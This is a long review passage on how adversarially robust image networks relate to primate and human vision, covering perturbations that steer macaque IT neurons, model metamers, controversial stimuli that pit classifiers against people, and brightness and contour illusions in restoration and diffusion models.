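Guo and colleagues wanted to know how far the worst perturbation of a given size could shift a site's response. They defined a site's sensitivity as follows:

```
                average over pictures x of [ maximum of |response(x + δ) − response(x)|  over all δ with L2 size ≤ ε ]
sensitivity  =  ------------------------------------------------------------------------------------------------------
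                standard deviation of the site's responses to unaltered pictures
```

If a site's response to photographs has a standard deviation of 40 spikes per second, and the worst perturbations shift it by 60 on average, its sensitivity is 1.5. Dividing by the standard deviation puts neurons and the units of an artificial network on the same scale.

Nobody can compute the gradient of a monkey's neuron, so the researchers used a network as a stand-in and improved it over six days of recording:

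1. Take a robust ResNet-50 and add one output for each of 21 recording sites.
2. Use the network's gradients to build perturbations that should raise or lower a site's response as much as possible.
3. Show the monkey the unaltered and perturbed pictures in shuffled order, for 100 milliseconds each.
4. Retrain the network on the measured responses, and repeat the next day with new photographs.

The effect of perturbations with an L2 norm of 1 grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. Adding random noise or blending in a photograph from another class had much less effect.

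Perturbations with the same budgets changed the responses of units in an ordinary ResNet-50 about ten times as much as those of the IT sites. Guo and colleagues then tested two robust networks, both trained with an L2 budget of 3, and found that their units were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites.

The figure for the monkey is a lower bound on the sites' sensitivity. The researchers had exact gradients for the artificial units and kept the best of 100 attacks, but they had only an imperfect stand-in for the IT sites, which may have missed perturbations that would have shifted the response further. When a response moved in the opposite direction to the prediction, they also subtracted the change from the average instead of adding it, so that random variation would not inflate the result.

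The comparison depends on which model layer is used to represent IT. Guo and colleagues measured units in the layer just before the class scores, but an earlier layer matched IT best in their screening. Units in that earlier layer might be more or less sensitive than the ones they measured.

A perturbation of L2 size 1 is smaller than changing one pixel from black to white, which has a size of √3 ≈ 1.73. To test whether people could see such changes, the researchers showed 50 online participants two pictures in quick succession and asked whether the pictures were identical. Participants were right 51% of the time at this size, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 97.4% of the time when the pictures were two different photographs, so they were paying attention.

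Slightly larger perturbations could override a site's preference for one kind of object. For 17 sites, the researchers found the ImageNet classes that produced the strongest and weakest responses, then perturbed photographs of the weakest (dogs, for one site). On average, a budget of roughly 2.5 to 4 raised the response to the level of the preferred class (the paper's text and figure give different averages). At a budget of 10, the perturbed pictures produced 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the preferred class. Yet these pictures, which were made with a robust network, did not usually look like the preferred class. A robust model's gradient can evidently produce a strong neural response without adding an object that people recognise.

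Guo and colleagues see an apparent paradox, since primate vision seems far more stable than its neurons. They suggest that object recognition may be less robust than people assume, or that the brain may correct the errors of single neurons by combining signals from many. Later experiments are consistent with both explanations. Perturbations generated from robust models change which animal people report, but only when they are much larger than the smallest that shifted these sites. A perturbation that shifts one site also does not necessarily shift the many others that recognition depends on.

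### Equal predictions, unequal control

In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 as tools for controlling neurons, which Guo and colleagues had not done. They recorded from parts of IT that respond to faces in two macaques. For each recording site, they fitted a weighted sum of each network's internal features to the site's responses to 800 photographs. On new photographs, the two networks predicted the responses of many sites almost equally well.

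The researchers then chose the five most reliable sites in each monkey and ten starting photographs. Using each network's gradients, they made 11 versions of every photograph, which should have moved the site's response in even steps from below its starting level to above it. The monkey saw these pictures the next day. The table gives the average correlation between the intended and the measured responses, with the standard deviation across the five sites:

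| | Images from the robust network | Images from the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.855 ± 0.055 | 0.470 ± 0.116 |
| Second monkey | 0.711 ± 0.123 | 0.308 ± 0.189 |

The robust network's images mostly changed the contours of faces, while the ordinary network's images changed textures such as hair and fur. Prince and colleagues also made pictures that one network predicted would raise firing at a recording site and the other predicted would lower it. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the measured firing.

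The ten sites are a narrow sample, since all were in face-selective areas and were chosen for their reliability. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes the same group's later recordings from five macaques, in the front part of IT or in two earlier visual areas, V3 and V4, with images from ten networks. Robust versions of both a ResNet and a vision transformer consistently moved responses as intended, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites, so the advantage is not limited to ResNet-50. The group's full study followed in 2026. According to the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), some of the study's target firing rates were far beyond the neurons' natural range, and leading models that had seemed to predict brain activity equally well differed in how precisely they could control it.

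It may seem odd that a model can predict a neuron well and control it badly. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain it with ordinary linear regression. Suppose a neuron responds only to a broad pattern a, which varies a lot among photographs, and ignores a fine pattern b, which hardly varies. A model fitted to noisy data might wrongly give b a large weight:

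```
true response    =  a
fitted response  =  a + 5b

standard deviation among photographs:   a: 1    b: 0.05
```

If a and b vary independently, the mistaken term changes the predictions little, and they still correlate with the true response at 1/√(1 + 0.25²) ≈ 0.97. But someone who uses the model to drive the neuron will change the picture along the weights (1, 5), which mostly changes b. A step of length 1 in that direction raises the predicted response by √26 ≈ 5.1 but the real one by only 1/√26 ≈ 0.2.

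This fits another of the group's findings, that networks which failed at control tended to produce fine-grained changes. Some of these networks could still predict which of another network's images would work. The theory implies this, because those images contained little of the misleading fine pattern. In Srinivas and colleagues' terms, the mistaken weight is off-manifold sensitivity. They argue that robust training removes this sensitivity. If so, it should improve control while hardly affecting predictions for photographs, which is what Prince and colleagues found.

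Conversely, training networks to match monkey IT seems to make them more robust and to bring their behaviour closer to people's, according to earlier work cited in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*.

### Moving one site and leaving the others alone

*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the group that ran the animal-category experiments, tests how selective this control can be. It reports six recording experiments in three macaques. On the first day of each experiment, the researchers recorded responses to at least 10,000 photographs, typically at about ten sites. Overnight, they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to those responses and used it to perturb new photographs, which the monkey saw the next day. Each perturbation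 had to raise the response of a chosen site or combination of sites while changing the other sites' responses as little as possible.

At one site, unaltered photographs produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second, and the perturbed versions produced an average of 514. Responses at the other sites typically changed little, and the researchers could barely see the perturbations. When the perturbations targeted combinations of sites, responses typically shifted in the intended direction by 2.7 standard deviations of the normal response, about 2.6 times the score for side effects.

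However, the side-effect score is a typical value for a single unwanted direction. With ten sites there are nine such directions, so the total unwanted change was √9 = 3 times the score. This was slightly larger than the intended change, though it was spread across nine directions. Part of the unwanted change varied from picture to picture and cancelled out on average, which raised the ratio of intended change to side-effect score from 2.6 to 4.9.

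Control also worked when the monkeys saw sequences of crops from smartphone photographs, timed to imitate a series of glances around a scene. But each perturbation had to be tailored to its picture. The network predicted that no single perturbation would have a consistent effect when added to every picture.

The network's control of IT was weaker and less precise than it predicted. Gaziv and colleagues could not tell whether this came from differences between monkeys, the network itself or how they fitted it to the recordings. They did not test an ordinary network, so their results show how well a robust model can control IT but not how much robust training contributes. The evidence for that contribution comes from Prince and Wang's group.

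### Predictions for the human brain

Researchers can rarely place electrodes in healthy people's brains, so McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used only existing brain scans in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*. Nobody was scanned while viewing the perturbed pictures, so the results describe how models of the brain respond to them.

The study used functional MRI scans, which track brain activity through blood flow, from four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs. It fitted 14 networks, as well as robust versions of ResNet-50, to activity in regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes. The networks predicted this activity about equally well. But perturbations with an L2 size of 5, which people in a pilot test could not detect, changed the predictions of the ordinary models far more than those of the robust ones.

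Perturbations made with one ordinary model also had little effect on the others. When McNeal and Ratan Murty allowed larger perturbations, those made with robust models transferred better and looked meaningful. Changes that should raise activity in the face region made pictures more face-like, and changes that should raise activity in the scene region turned people into parts of the background. Transfer was strongest between robust models, but these all had the same architecture, so some of the transfer may come from their similarity to each other and not to the brain.

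McNeal and Ratan Murty reason that a good brain model should not change its prediction when people cannot see the change in the picture. The monkey recordings make this assumption doubtful, since Guo and colleagues shifted the responses of real IT sites with changes that people could hardly detect. A scan averages over many neurons, so its signal may be steadier than a single site's. Finding out how steady would require scanning people while they look at the perturbed pictures, and McNeal and Ratan Murty say that new experiments must test their predictions.

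### What control of neurons leaves open

In the experiments of Guo, Gaziv and their colleagues, the monkeys only had to look at a dot or a fixed point while pictures appeared. They did not report what they saw, so a strong response from a face-selective site does not show that the monkey saw a face. The Transmitter's *Cortical activity toggles between seen, unseen images* (2026) describes a study in which awareness of an image did not always coincide with the brain activity that tracks it. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to nearly the same percept, which would explain why their perturbations had large effects on neurons but were nearly invisible. They leave the effect on perception for future work.

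*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior (2025)* used a model to guide electrical stimulation of high-level visual cortex in two macaques, which changed how they performed in a visual recognition task. The picture stays the same during stimulation, so a changed answer cannot be a correct response to a changed picture. When the image is perturbed instead, the changed response may be correct. For example, if a robust model strengthens the contours of a face and a face-selective site fires more, the site may be working normally.

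Reznik and colleagues' point about partial correspondence applies to these recordings as well as to human answers. Suppose a neuron's response rises fastest in one direction of image space and the model's gradient points 60 degrees away from it. A small change along the model's gradient still produces half the largest possible increase, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. The correlation between intended and measured responses could even be perfect, since correlation does not depend on the size of the steps. A network could therefore control face-selective neurons well and still place the boundary between cats and dogs differently from people.

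## Images built to make robust models and people disagree

Perturbations made with robust models change people's answers and drive monkey neurons, but a model could produce such perturbations even if it matched human vision only in part. Researchers have therefore also searched for images that models and people label differently, and have found many, even for some of the most robust ImageNet models.

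### Why searching for disagreement is a more severe test

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) describe in *Controversial stimuli* how a network could agree with people for the wrong reasons. Owners tend to photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could learn to separate pets from wild animals partly by the traces cameras leave in pictures. It would label new photographs from the same sources much as people do. Only unusual images, such as a wolf photographed with a phone, would expose the difference.

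A test of transfer might also miss it, because a change along the network's gradient would alter ears and fur as well as camera traces, and people would respond to the ears and fur.

A search for disagreement looks for images that the network and people classify differently. If both drew exactly the same boundaries between categories, the search would find none, so an empty search would be strong evidence of a match. Finding such images is easier to overinterpret, because it shows that they exist but not how often they would appear in ordinary use.

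Standard adversarial attacks also search for images that models and people classify differently, but they rely on the assumption that slightly altering an image doesn't change the correct answer. Researchers can avoid that assumption by asking people what each finished image shows.

### Changes that people see and robust models ignore

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) reversed the usual attack in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They altered pictures until people gave a new label, then checked whether networks still gave the old one. They call a picture that still gets the old label an invariance adversarial example, because the network's answer stays the same when it should change.

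Such pictures are hard to avoid because norms measure visual similarity poorly. In one ImageNet photograph, a change of L2 size 19 replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size was barely noticeable. A network that resists every change of size 19 must label the pineapple a goldfinch. A network that resists only smaller changes avoids that mistake but may still fail on larger, noise-like changes that people ignore. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure without this conflict is as hard as classifying every image correctly, because anyone with such a measure could label a new image by copying the label of the nearest labeled example.

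The tests used MNIST's handwritten digits, the only image set on which networks at the time could resist large perturbations. For each of 100 test digits, a program slightly rotated and shifted examples of other digits, found the closest one, and used it as a guide for altering the test digit. One version of the attack kept the number of altered pixels (the L0 norm) small, changing about 26 of the 784 pixels on average when it succeeded. The other limited the change to any one pixel (the L-infinity norm) to 0.3 or 0.4 of the full brightness range.

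Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. The table also shows how often two networks gave the new label, on pictures for which people's most common answer had changed:

| Alteration | Successful alterations | Ordinary network gave the new label | Adversarially trained network gave the new label |
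|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (L0) | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| L-infinity 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| L-infinity 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The adversarially trained network had a training budget of 0.3, so the middle row is the fairest test of it. In that row, it never gave the new label. Four other robust networks also did worse than the ordinary one on all three kinds of alteration. Among networks trained with different budgets, those with larger budgets agreed less with people, and even those with budgets below 0.1 did worse than a network with no defence.

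One of the networks came with a proof that, for 87% of test digits, it would keep its correct label under any change within an L-infinity budget of 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. One of the researchers then edited 50 digits by hand, within the same budget. People gave a new label to 88% of these, and the network's label matched theirs on just 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the label stays the same, so the network can be wrong when a change within the budget turns one digit into another.

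The model changed its answer along with people on the deceptive CIFAR-10 pictures, but the digit networks kept the original label when people did not. A benchmark based on original labels would count these failures as correct answers.

It may seem surprising that a network can ignore a real change of digit without losing accuracy on the test set. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a simple mathematical model, here with illustrative numbers:

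```
                  size    how often its sign matches the true class
true feature      0.5     always
side feature      1       50.5% in general, 95.5% in the collected data
```

An attacker allowed changes of up to 0.6 can reverse the true feature but not the side feature. Robust training therefore favours the side feature, and the resulting classifier is right on about 95% of the collected data even under attack. But when someone reverses the true feature, the classifier keeps its original answer even though the correct answer has changed. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is such a side feature. It predicts the digit 8 fairly well there and is hard to disguise, but in handwriting generally it probably has little to do with which digit someone wrote.

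If this explanation is right, training on more varied images should raise agreement with people. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training did raise it, but networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than the ordinary network.

A budget of 0.4 is 102 brightness steps, while the leaderboards allow four or eight, so these percentages do not apply to photographs. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same conflict to appear in photographs once networks can resist larger changes.

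### Images that a network treats as equivalent

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, dropped the limit on the size of the change. Their method takes its name from colour vision, where two physically different lights can look identical. Scientists call these lights metamers. A model metamer is a synthetic image that gives a network nearly the same internal response as a particular photograph. Feather and colleagues made them as follows:

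1. Show the network a photograph and record its activity at a chosen stage.
2. Start a new image from random noise.
3. Change the noise along the network's gradient, for 24,000 steps, to bring its activity at that stage closer to the photograph's.
4. Keep the image only if the match is far better than for random pairs of pictures and the network gives both images the same label.

The networks pass signals only forwards, so a match at one stage produces a match at every later stage. If a network ignores only differences that don't affect how people recognise objects, people should be able to name the object in each metamer.

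Feather and colleagues started from 400 photographs in 16 categories. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise mask, and then chose one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right 6% of the time. Most comparisons involved about 20 people, who typically classified at least 89% of the unaltered photographs correctly.

Metamers from the early stages of ten ordinary networks looked much like the original photographs, and people could recognise them. People recognised fewer metamers from later stages and were close to chance on those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. Yet the networks recognised these metamers as well as they recognised the photographs.

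Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise in every comparison. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not, so the benefit did not come just from training on noisy images. Making an ordinary network's metamers smoother also helped, but less than adversarial training did. For every robust network tested, people still recognised late-stage metamers less well than photographs.

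In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They showed people a matched image and asked whether it looked more like the original photograph or the noise the search had started from. People chose the photograph 99.5% of the time for a robust ResNet-50, compared with 5.3% for an ordinary one. This test is lenient, because even a faint trace of the photograph would decide the answer. In a harder version, people had to match each image from the robust network to one of three similar photographs, and they were right 97% of the time. Robust training did not always work this well. For a robust VGG16, an older kind of convolutional network, people chose the original only 38.8% of the time on CIFAR-10.

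Nanda and colleagues then changed the search to find images that still matched the network's internal response to a photograph but looked as different from the photograph as possible. Alignment dropped to near zero for almost all the networks, including robust ones. They measured this drop with an automated similarity score, and the search was designed to lower a score of the same kind, so judgements from people would be stronger evidence. The experiment suggests that a robust network can respond the same way to very different pictures, even if a search without the added requirement rarely finds them.

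Resisting attacks and having recognisable metamers are different properties. A robust network gives the right label to images that people cannot tell apart from a photograph. The metamer test instead checks whether people give the right label to images that produce the same internal response in the network as the photograph. A network that labelled every image "cat" would be right about any photograph of a cat, however it was altered, but it would also label static "cat". Sampling a model's perceptual manifold also tests whether people recognise images that the network treats as equivalent, but those images only need to share a label, not an internal response.

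A model's robustness is also only loosely related to how well people recognise its metamers. Feather and colleagues measured both in 25 adversarially trained networks and found a rank correlation of 0.31 for final-stage metamers, which was not statistically significant. They also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. The version that filtered out fine detail before each reduction in resolution had much more recognisable metamers than the version with a first stage modelled on the visual cortex.

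Much of what ordinary networks ignore seems to be specific to each network. Other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50, and so did people. Both found metamers from robust networks easier to recognise. Across 219 stages of different visual networks, people tended to recognise best the metamers that other networks recognised best. Feather and colleagues conclude that adversarial training removes some of a network's peculiarities. No robust network's metamers were fully recognisable, so the training evidently leaves other peculiarities in place.

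### Setting two models against each other

Golan and colleagues used a second network to find the contested images. A controversial stimulus is an image to which two models give confident, different answers. The models cannot both be right, so people's answers always count against at least one of them. To find such images, the researchers started with random noise and changed it to raise this score:

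```
score for "A sees a 3, B sees a 7"  =  the smallest of
    p_A(3),   1 − p_A(7),   p_B(7),   1 − p_B(3)
```

If model A gives 3 a probability of 0.95 and 7 a probability of 0.10, while model B gives 7 a probability of 0.90 and 3 a probability of 0.20, the four values are 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80, and the score is the lowest, 0.80. The probabilities need not add up to 1 because the researchers adapted the models to judge each class separately, which allows an image to contain several classes or none.

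The researchers compared nine handwritten-digit models using 720 controversial images and 30 people. They compared seven CIFAR-10 models using two sets of 420 controversial images, with 30 people for each set. Participants rated how likely each class was to be present in each image.

People differ in their answers, so even a perfect model of the average viewer could not predict every response. The noise ceiling is the best score a model could reach. If nine people call an image a lion and one calls it a frog, no single prediction can match more than nine of the ten. Researchers usually estimate a lower and an upper limit for the ceiling. They get the lower limit by predicting each person's answers from everyone else's, and the upper limit by using the single set of predictions that best fits the whole group.

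Images built to make two ordinary digit models disagree usually looked meaningless to people. When one of the two models had L2 adversarial training, the images showed traces of a digit, and people tended to see the digit that the robust model predicted. The digit model with L-infinity training did no better overall than the ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, both robust models predicted people's ratings better than all the ordinary models did. Reznik and colleagues summarise the 2020 results the same way, but add that images built to make two robust models disagree were often unrecognisable.

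The best predictions came from models that had learned what images of each class look like, whether or not they had also learned to tell the classes apart. But no model reached even the lower limit of the noise ceiling, and some ordinary models were better than these at predicting people's answers to unaltered images. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte says in a Zuckerman Institute interview, *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), that "we usually find that all our current models are wrong".

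In pilot tests for the CIFAR-10 experiment, some participants rated every class zero when an image did not look natural. The researchers therefore told participants that every image contained hints of at least one category, and promised a bonus for detecting objects that were hard to recognise. As a result, the ratings measure what the images resembled more than what people would have reported seeing without prompting.

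Unrecognisable images also reveal little about the boundaries between categories. A classifier trained to tell cats from trucks doesn't learn to tell either from static. Labelling static "cat" is an obvious mistake, but it doesn't show where the classifier's boundary between cats and trucks lies.

### Robust ImageNet models against 60 people

Reznik and colleagues wanted images in which people would see an object, so they searched among images made by the generator BigGAN rather than changing pixels directly. BigGAN produces an image from 128 random numbers and a choice of ImageNet class. The search adjusted those 128 numbers and two more that set the mixture of two classes. In each of up to 500 rounds, it tried 22 candidates and moved towards the ones on which the two classifiers disagreed most. It used only the classifiers' outputs, so a defence that hides or distorts gradients would not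 have blocked it.

The researchers chose two convolutional classifiers, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L, all adversarially trained with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The four models form six pairs, and the two models in a pair can be assigned different classes in 56 ways from a set of eight ImageNet classes, including lion, race car and container ship. Three images for each combination of model pair and class assignment gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. Eight searches per combination supplied all but 17 of them, and extra searches supplied the rest.

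Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, and ten people judged every image. With no time limit, they chose between the two classes that the models favoured, and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They did not know that the labels came from opposing models. Each classifier was a target for half of the images:

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Robust accuracy | Agreement with people on images that targeted it (95% confidence interval) |
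|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% (47.3 to 55.3) |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 50.8% (46.7 to 54.8) |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 49.3% (45.3 to 53.3) |
| ViT-B | 74.7% | 49.7% | 48.6% (44.5 to 52.4) |

By contrast, a person's answer matched the majority answer of the other nine people who saw the image 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. People evidently saw much the same things in these images, so confusion among them cannot explain the classifiers' low figures. Even on images that all ten people labelled the same way, the classifiers agreed with them 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people were certain, the classifiers agreed with them 48.0% to 52.6% of the time.

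### What an even split means

The four figures in the table average exactly 50.0% because of the experiment's design, so this average is not evidence that the classifiers were guessing. If one model favours "lion" and the other "race car", and people must choose one of those labels, every answer matches exactly one model. The two models' agreement rates on those images therefore add up to 100%, whatever people see. The average would have been 50% even if one of the classifiers had been a perfect model of human vision.

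People could still have favoured one model over another. Suppose ResNet-101 had matched people as well as they match one another, about 86% of the time, and the other three models had been equally good. ResNet-101 would have scored 86% against each of them. Each of the others would have scored 14% against ResNet-101 and 50% against the other two, for an average of 38%. The average across all four models would still have been 50%, even though people clearly favoured ResNet-101.

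People's answers did not reliably favor either model in any pair, with splits between 42.1% and 57.9%. The experiment may have missed small differences between the models, but the confidence intervals are far from 86%.

Reznik and colleagues also checked that one classifier could still outperform the others, even though the search had targeted them all. They simulated people whose probabilities of choosing each label came from one classifier's outputs, and adjusted the variability so that these people agreed with one another as much as the real participants did. The classifier behind the simulated answers scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on the images that targeted it. A classifier that captured the average person's preferences would therefore have stood out in the real experiment.

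A measure that accounts for confidence is less constrained by this arithmetic, because a model can score better by being less confident when it disagrees with people. On a scale from −1 to 1, ConvNeXt-L scored 0.148 and ResNet-101 scored 0.102, both reliably above zero, while the two transformers' scores were not. So the convolutional models corresponded with people on these images, but only weakly.

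### Models that the search did not target

The constraint does not apply to models outside the pair being compared, which could agree with people on every image. When Reznik and colleagues tested each of the four classifiers on images built from pairs of the other three, agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. Much of the disagreement was therefore specific to the model under attack, as it was with the metamers.

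The researchers also tested 17 other robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard on all 1,008 images. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The 81.3% figure is below the noise ceiling because it compares individuals, whose answers are less reliable than a majority's. Guessing would give 50% agreement, so the models' margin over chance (17.3 points) was a little over half of people's (31.3 points). The best of the 17 models reached 73.2%. The models agreed with one another 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people, so they do not appear to share a consistent alternative to human categories.

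Greater robustness did not detectably improve models' agreement with people. Reznik and colleagues tested whether two measures of this agreement correlated with model size, ordinary accuracy or robust accuracy. The rank correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was statistically significant. With 17 models, a correlation would have to be around 0.5 to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. However, Feather and colleagues also found only a weak correlation among 25 networks. A model's place on the leaderboard is unlikely to be a good guide to how closely it matches people.

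All 21 models in the study were robust, so the results do not show how an ordinary model would have done on the same images. They are compatible with robust training bringing models closer to people, as the 2020 experiments and the metamers suggest, while still leaving a large gap between the two.

### How the same kind of model can pass one test and fail another

Reznik and colleagues argue that adversarial training controls a model's answers only near natural images. A rough calculation shows how small that region is. With a budget of 4/255 for each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture, a perturbation has an L2 size of at most about 6, while two photographs are typically about 130 apart. Training therefore controls the answers for only about the first twentieth of the distance from one photograph to another, and the boundary between their categories could lie almost anywhere beyond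 that. The generator's images did not have to be close to any photograph, yet people often labelled them consistently.

This is probably not the whole explanation. Gaziv and colleagues trained their models with an L2 budget of 3, yet perturbations of size 30 still steered people's judgments. A robust model's gradient evidently remains meaningful well outside the range covered in training, at least along paths that start from a photograph and raise the score of one class. Reznik and colleagues searched for images on which two such models disagree, where a partial match between models and people is least likely to hold.

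The results also conflict less than they appear to from the percentages. Whenever people agreed on "lion" for one of the controversial images, that image counted as a successful transfer for the model that favoured "lion" and a failure for the one that favoured "race car". Two models that each partly match human vision, about equally well, would produce an even split of this kind.

A difference in training may also have contributed. Gaziv and colleagues found that L2 training gave much better control over people's answers than L-infinity training, and Reznik and colleagues tested only models developed for the L-infinity budget of 4/255. Reznik's group says its results may not hold for other definitions of robustness. The group also used models that others had trained with different data and methods, and had only one trained copy of each, so it cannot tell whether a difference between two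 models comes from the architecture, the training or the random starting point.

Another limitation is that the search used each classifier's outputs to find its weak points, and nobody can do the same with a person's brain. If they could, individual people might turn out to have blind spots that others don't share. Feather and colleagues doubt that every system that recognises objects must have such peculiarities, because changes in training and architecture reduce them in networks. Human vision could therefore have few of them, but the network results don't show that it does.

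The comparison with the 17 untargeted models is fairer, because the search targeted neither them nor the participants. It still favours people somewhat, because several of the 17 have the same kinds of architecture as the targeted classifiers and may share some of their weaknesses, whereas no one selected the images to be difficult for people. Wei and colleagues took a step towards a more equal test by tailoring handwritten digits to pairs of participants so that the two would read them differently. Doing the same with photographs of objects would show how much of the 14-point gap remains when the images also target individual people.

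## Classical illusions in networks trained on images and video

Classical illusions involve simpler judgements than object recognition does. A viewer judges which patch is lighter or whether a ring is turning, and an instrument can check the answer. Some networks trained on ordinary photographs or video make errors in the same direction as people, though often only for some versions of an illusion. Nearly all of this research used models without robust training, and none of the studies below reports results for an adversarially trained network. The studies therefore show that illusion-like responses can arise without robust training, but not whether robust training would make those responses more like people's. Research on illusions in robust classifiers mostly uses a different method, which follows the models' gradients.

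### How to measure an illusion in a network

An image network cannot report which of two grey squares looks lighter, unless it also has a language model to answer questions. Researchers have to infer the answer, and they usually look in one of three places:

- The output image. A restoration network takes in a damaged photograph and returns a cleaner one. Researchers give it two identical grey squares on different backgrounds and compare the squares in its output.
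- Internal responses. A classifier's output contains no brightness values, so researchers compare its activity at the locations of the two squares.
- A decoder. Researchers fit a weighted sum of a network's internal responses to a known quantity, such as the position of an object in ordinary pictures. They then apply the same weights under the conditions that produce an illusion in people.

In *On the synthesis of visual illusions using deep generative models*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2022) compared the two squares in each output image by subtracting the average value of the left square from that of the right, so the sign shows which square came out lighter. Their measure for a classifier's internal responses gives only the size of the difference, so it cannot distinguish a human-like illusion from its reverse.

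Even when a network outputs an image, researchers have to choose which pixels to measure. Suppose a square is five pixels wide, every pixel has a value of 0.50, and the network returns 0.58, 0.52, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.58. The central pixel has not changed, but the average has risen to 0.54. Gomez-Villa and colleagues sketch outputs where the average can also mislead, although a plot of the values across the whole picture clearly shows the illusion.

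A decoder can also create a spurious effect. If a network's responses change for a reason unrelated to position, the decoder's existing weights will still turn that change into a new position estimate. A convincing illusion should therefore shift the estimate in the direction people report, and reversing the illusion should reverse the shift.

### Brightness and colour

Gomez-Villa and colleagues found in 2019 that convolutional networks trained to restore photographs reproduced some classical brightness illusions. They suggest that the training task may explain this, because the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the visual cortex, may also clean up those signals.

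Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Art of Deception*, looked for the same effects in diffusion models, which normally turn noise into pictures. The researchers ran Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, in the opposite direction. They started with an illusion, moved it a few steps towards noise, and decoded the result to see how the colours and grey values had changed. Each step follows this formula:

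```
picture at step t  =  √a_t × original picture  +  √(1 − a_t) × noise predicted by the network
```

The number a_t falls from near 1 towards 0 as the steps proceed. The first term scales down the pixel values of identical squares by the same factor, so any difference between them must come from the predicted noise, which depends on the whole picture. With the simultaneous-contrast figure, the two squares gradually diverged in brightness, and the one on the black background became lighter, as it looks to people.

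The researchers then tested 22,366 greyscale pictures in which people see certain regions as darker than they are. They counted a success if a region came out darker than in the original, and repeated the count with stricter requirements:

| Method | Any darkening | Below 90% of original value | Below 80% of original value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, 10 steps | 100% | 98.9% | 84.2% |
| Diffusion model, 5 steps | 99.9% | 91.4% | 44.0% |
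| ODOG, a hand-built model of human brightness vision | 72.4% | 57.1% | 36.6% |
| A restoration network | 71.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion's compression stage alone | 73.2% | 0.1% | 0% |

Under the loosest requirement, the restoration network scores 71%, about as well as ODOG. But compressing and decompressing the picture gives the same score, so this result is weak evidence of an illusion. When the requirement is 10% darkening, the restoration network's score drops to zero, while ODOG still succeeds on more than half of the pictures. The diffusion model does best throughout, though under the strictest requirement its score is nearly twice as high with ten steps as with five.

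Another weakness of this measure is that it checks only the marked region, so a process that darkened the entire picture would also score 100%. The demonstration with two squares avoids this problem because it compares one patch with another. On three smaller sets of colour illusions, the ten-step method matched the human answer on 90% to 100% of the pictures. One of these sets must be tiny, since every method's score on it is a multiple of one sixth.

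The method works poorly for illusions that depend on small regions, because moving a picture towards noise destroys fine detail before anyone can measure it.

### Edges that are not there

Illusory contours are a harder test, because a network has no change in brightness to detect. *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception of abutting grating illusory contours* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier attempts, including a network with predictive feedback designed to respond to the Kanizsa square. In such a network, higher layers predict the activity of lower ones, and the network uses the prediction error to correct its activity over several rounds.

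The developers first trained the network to reconstruct natural photographs so that it could learn what object outlines usually look like. They then trained it to distinguish real squares from discs with a wedge missing, turned in random directions. In the test, the discs faced one another to form an illusory square, an arrangement the network had not seen. It classified more of these figures as squares than comparable networks without feedback did.

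That result alone would not show that the network filled in the edges. The network had to output one of two labels for a figure that contained neither a real square nor randomly turned discs, and it might have output "square" because the cuts in the discs resemble corners. The developers therefore also examined the network's reconstructions of the picture, where the illusory shape appeared in the brightness values. This is stronger evidence because the reconstructions did not have to fit either label.

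The developers also removed parts of the design and found that the effect depended on both the training on natural photographs and the feedback that corrected errors. Adding the same kind of feedback to VGG, a deeper classifier, also produced the effect. Zhang and colleagues object that the classification result came from averaging nine versions of the network, so it does not show that any single version responds reliably.

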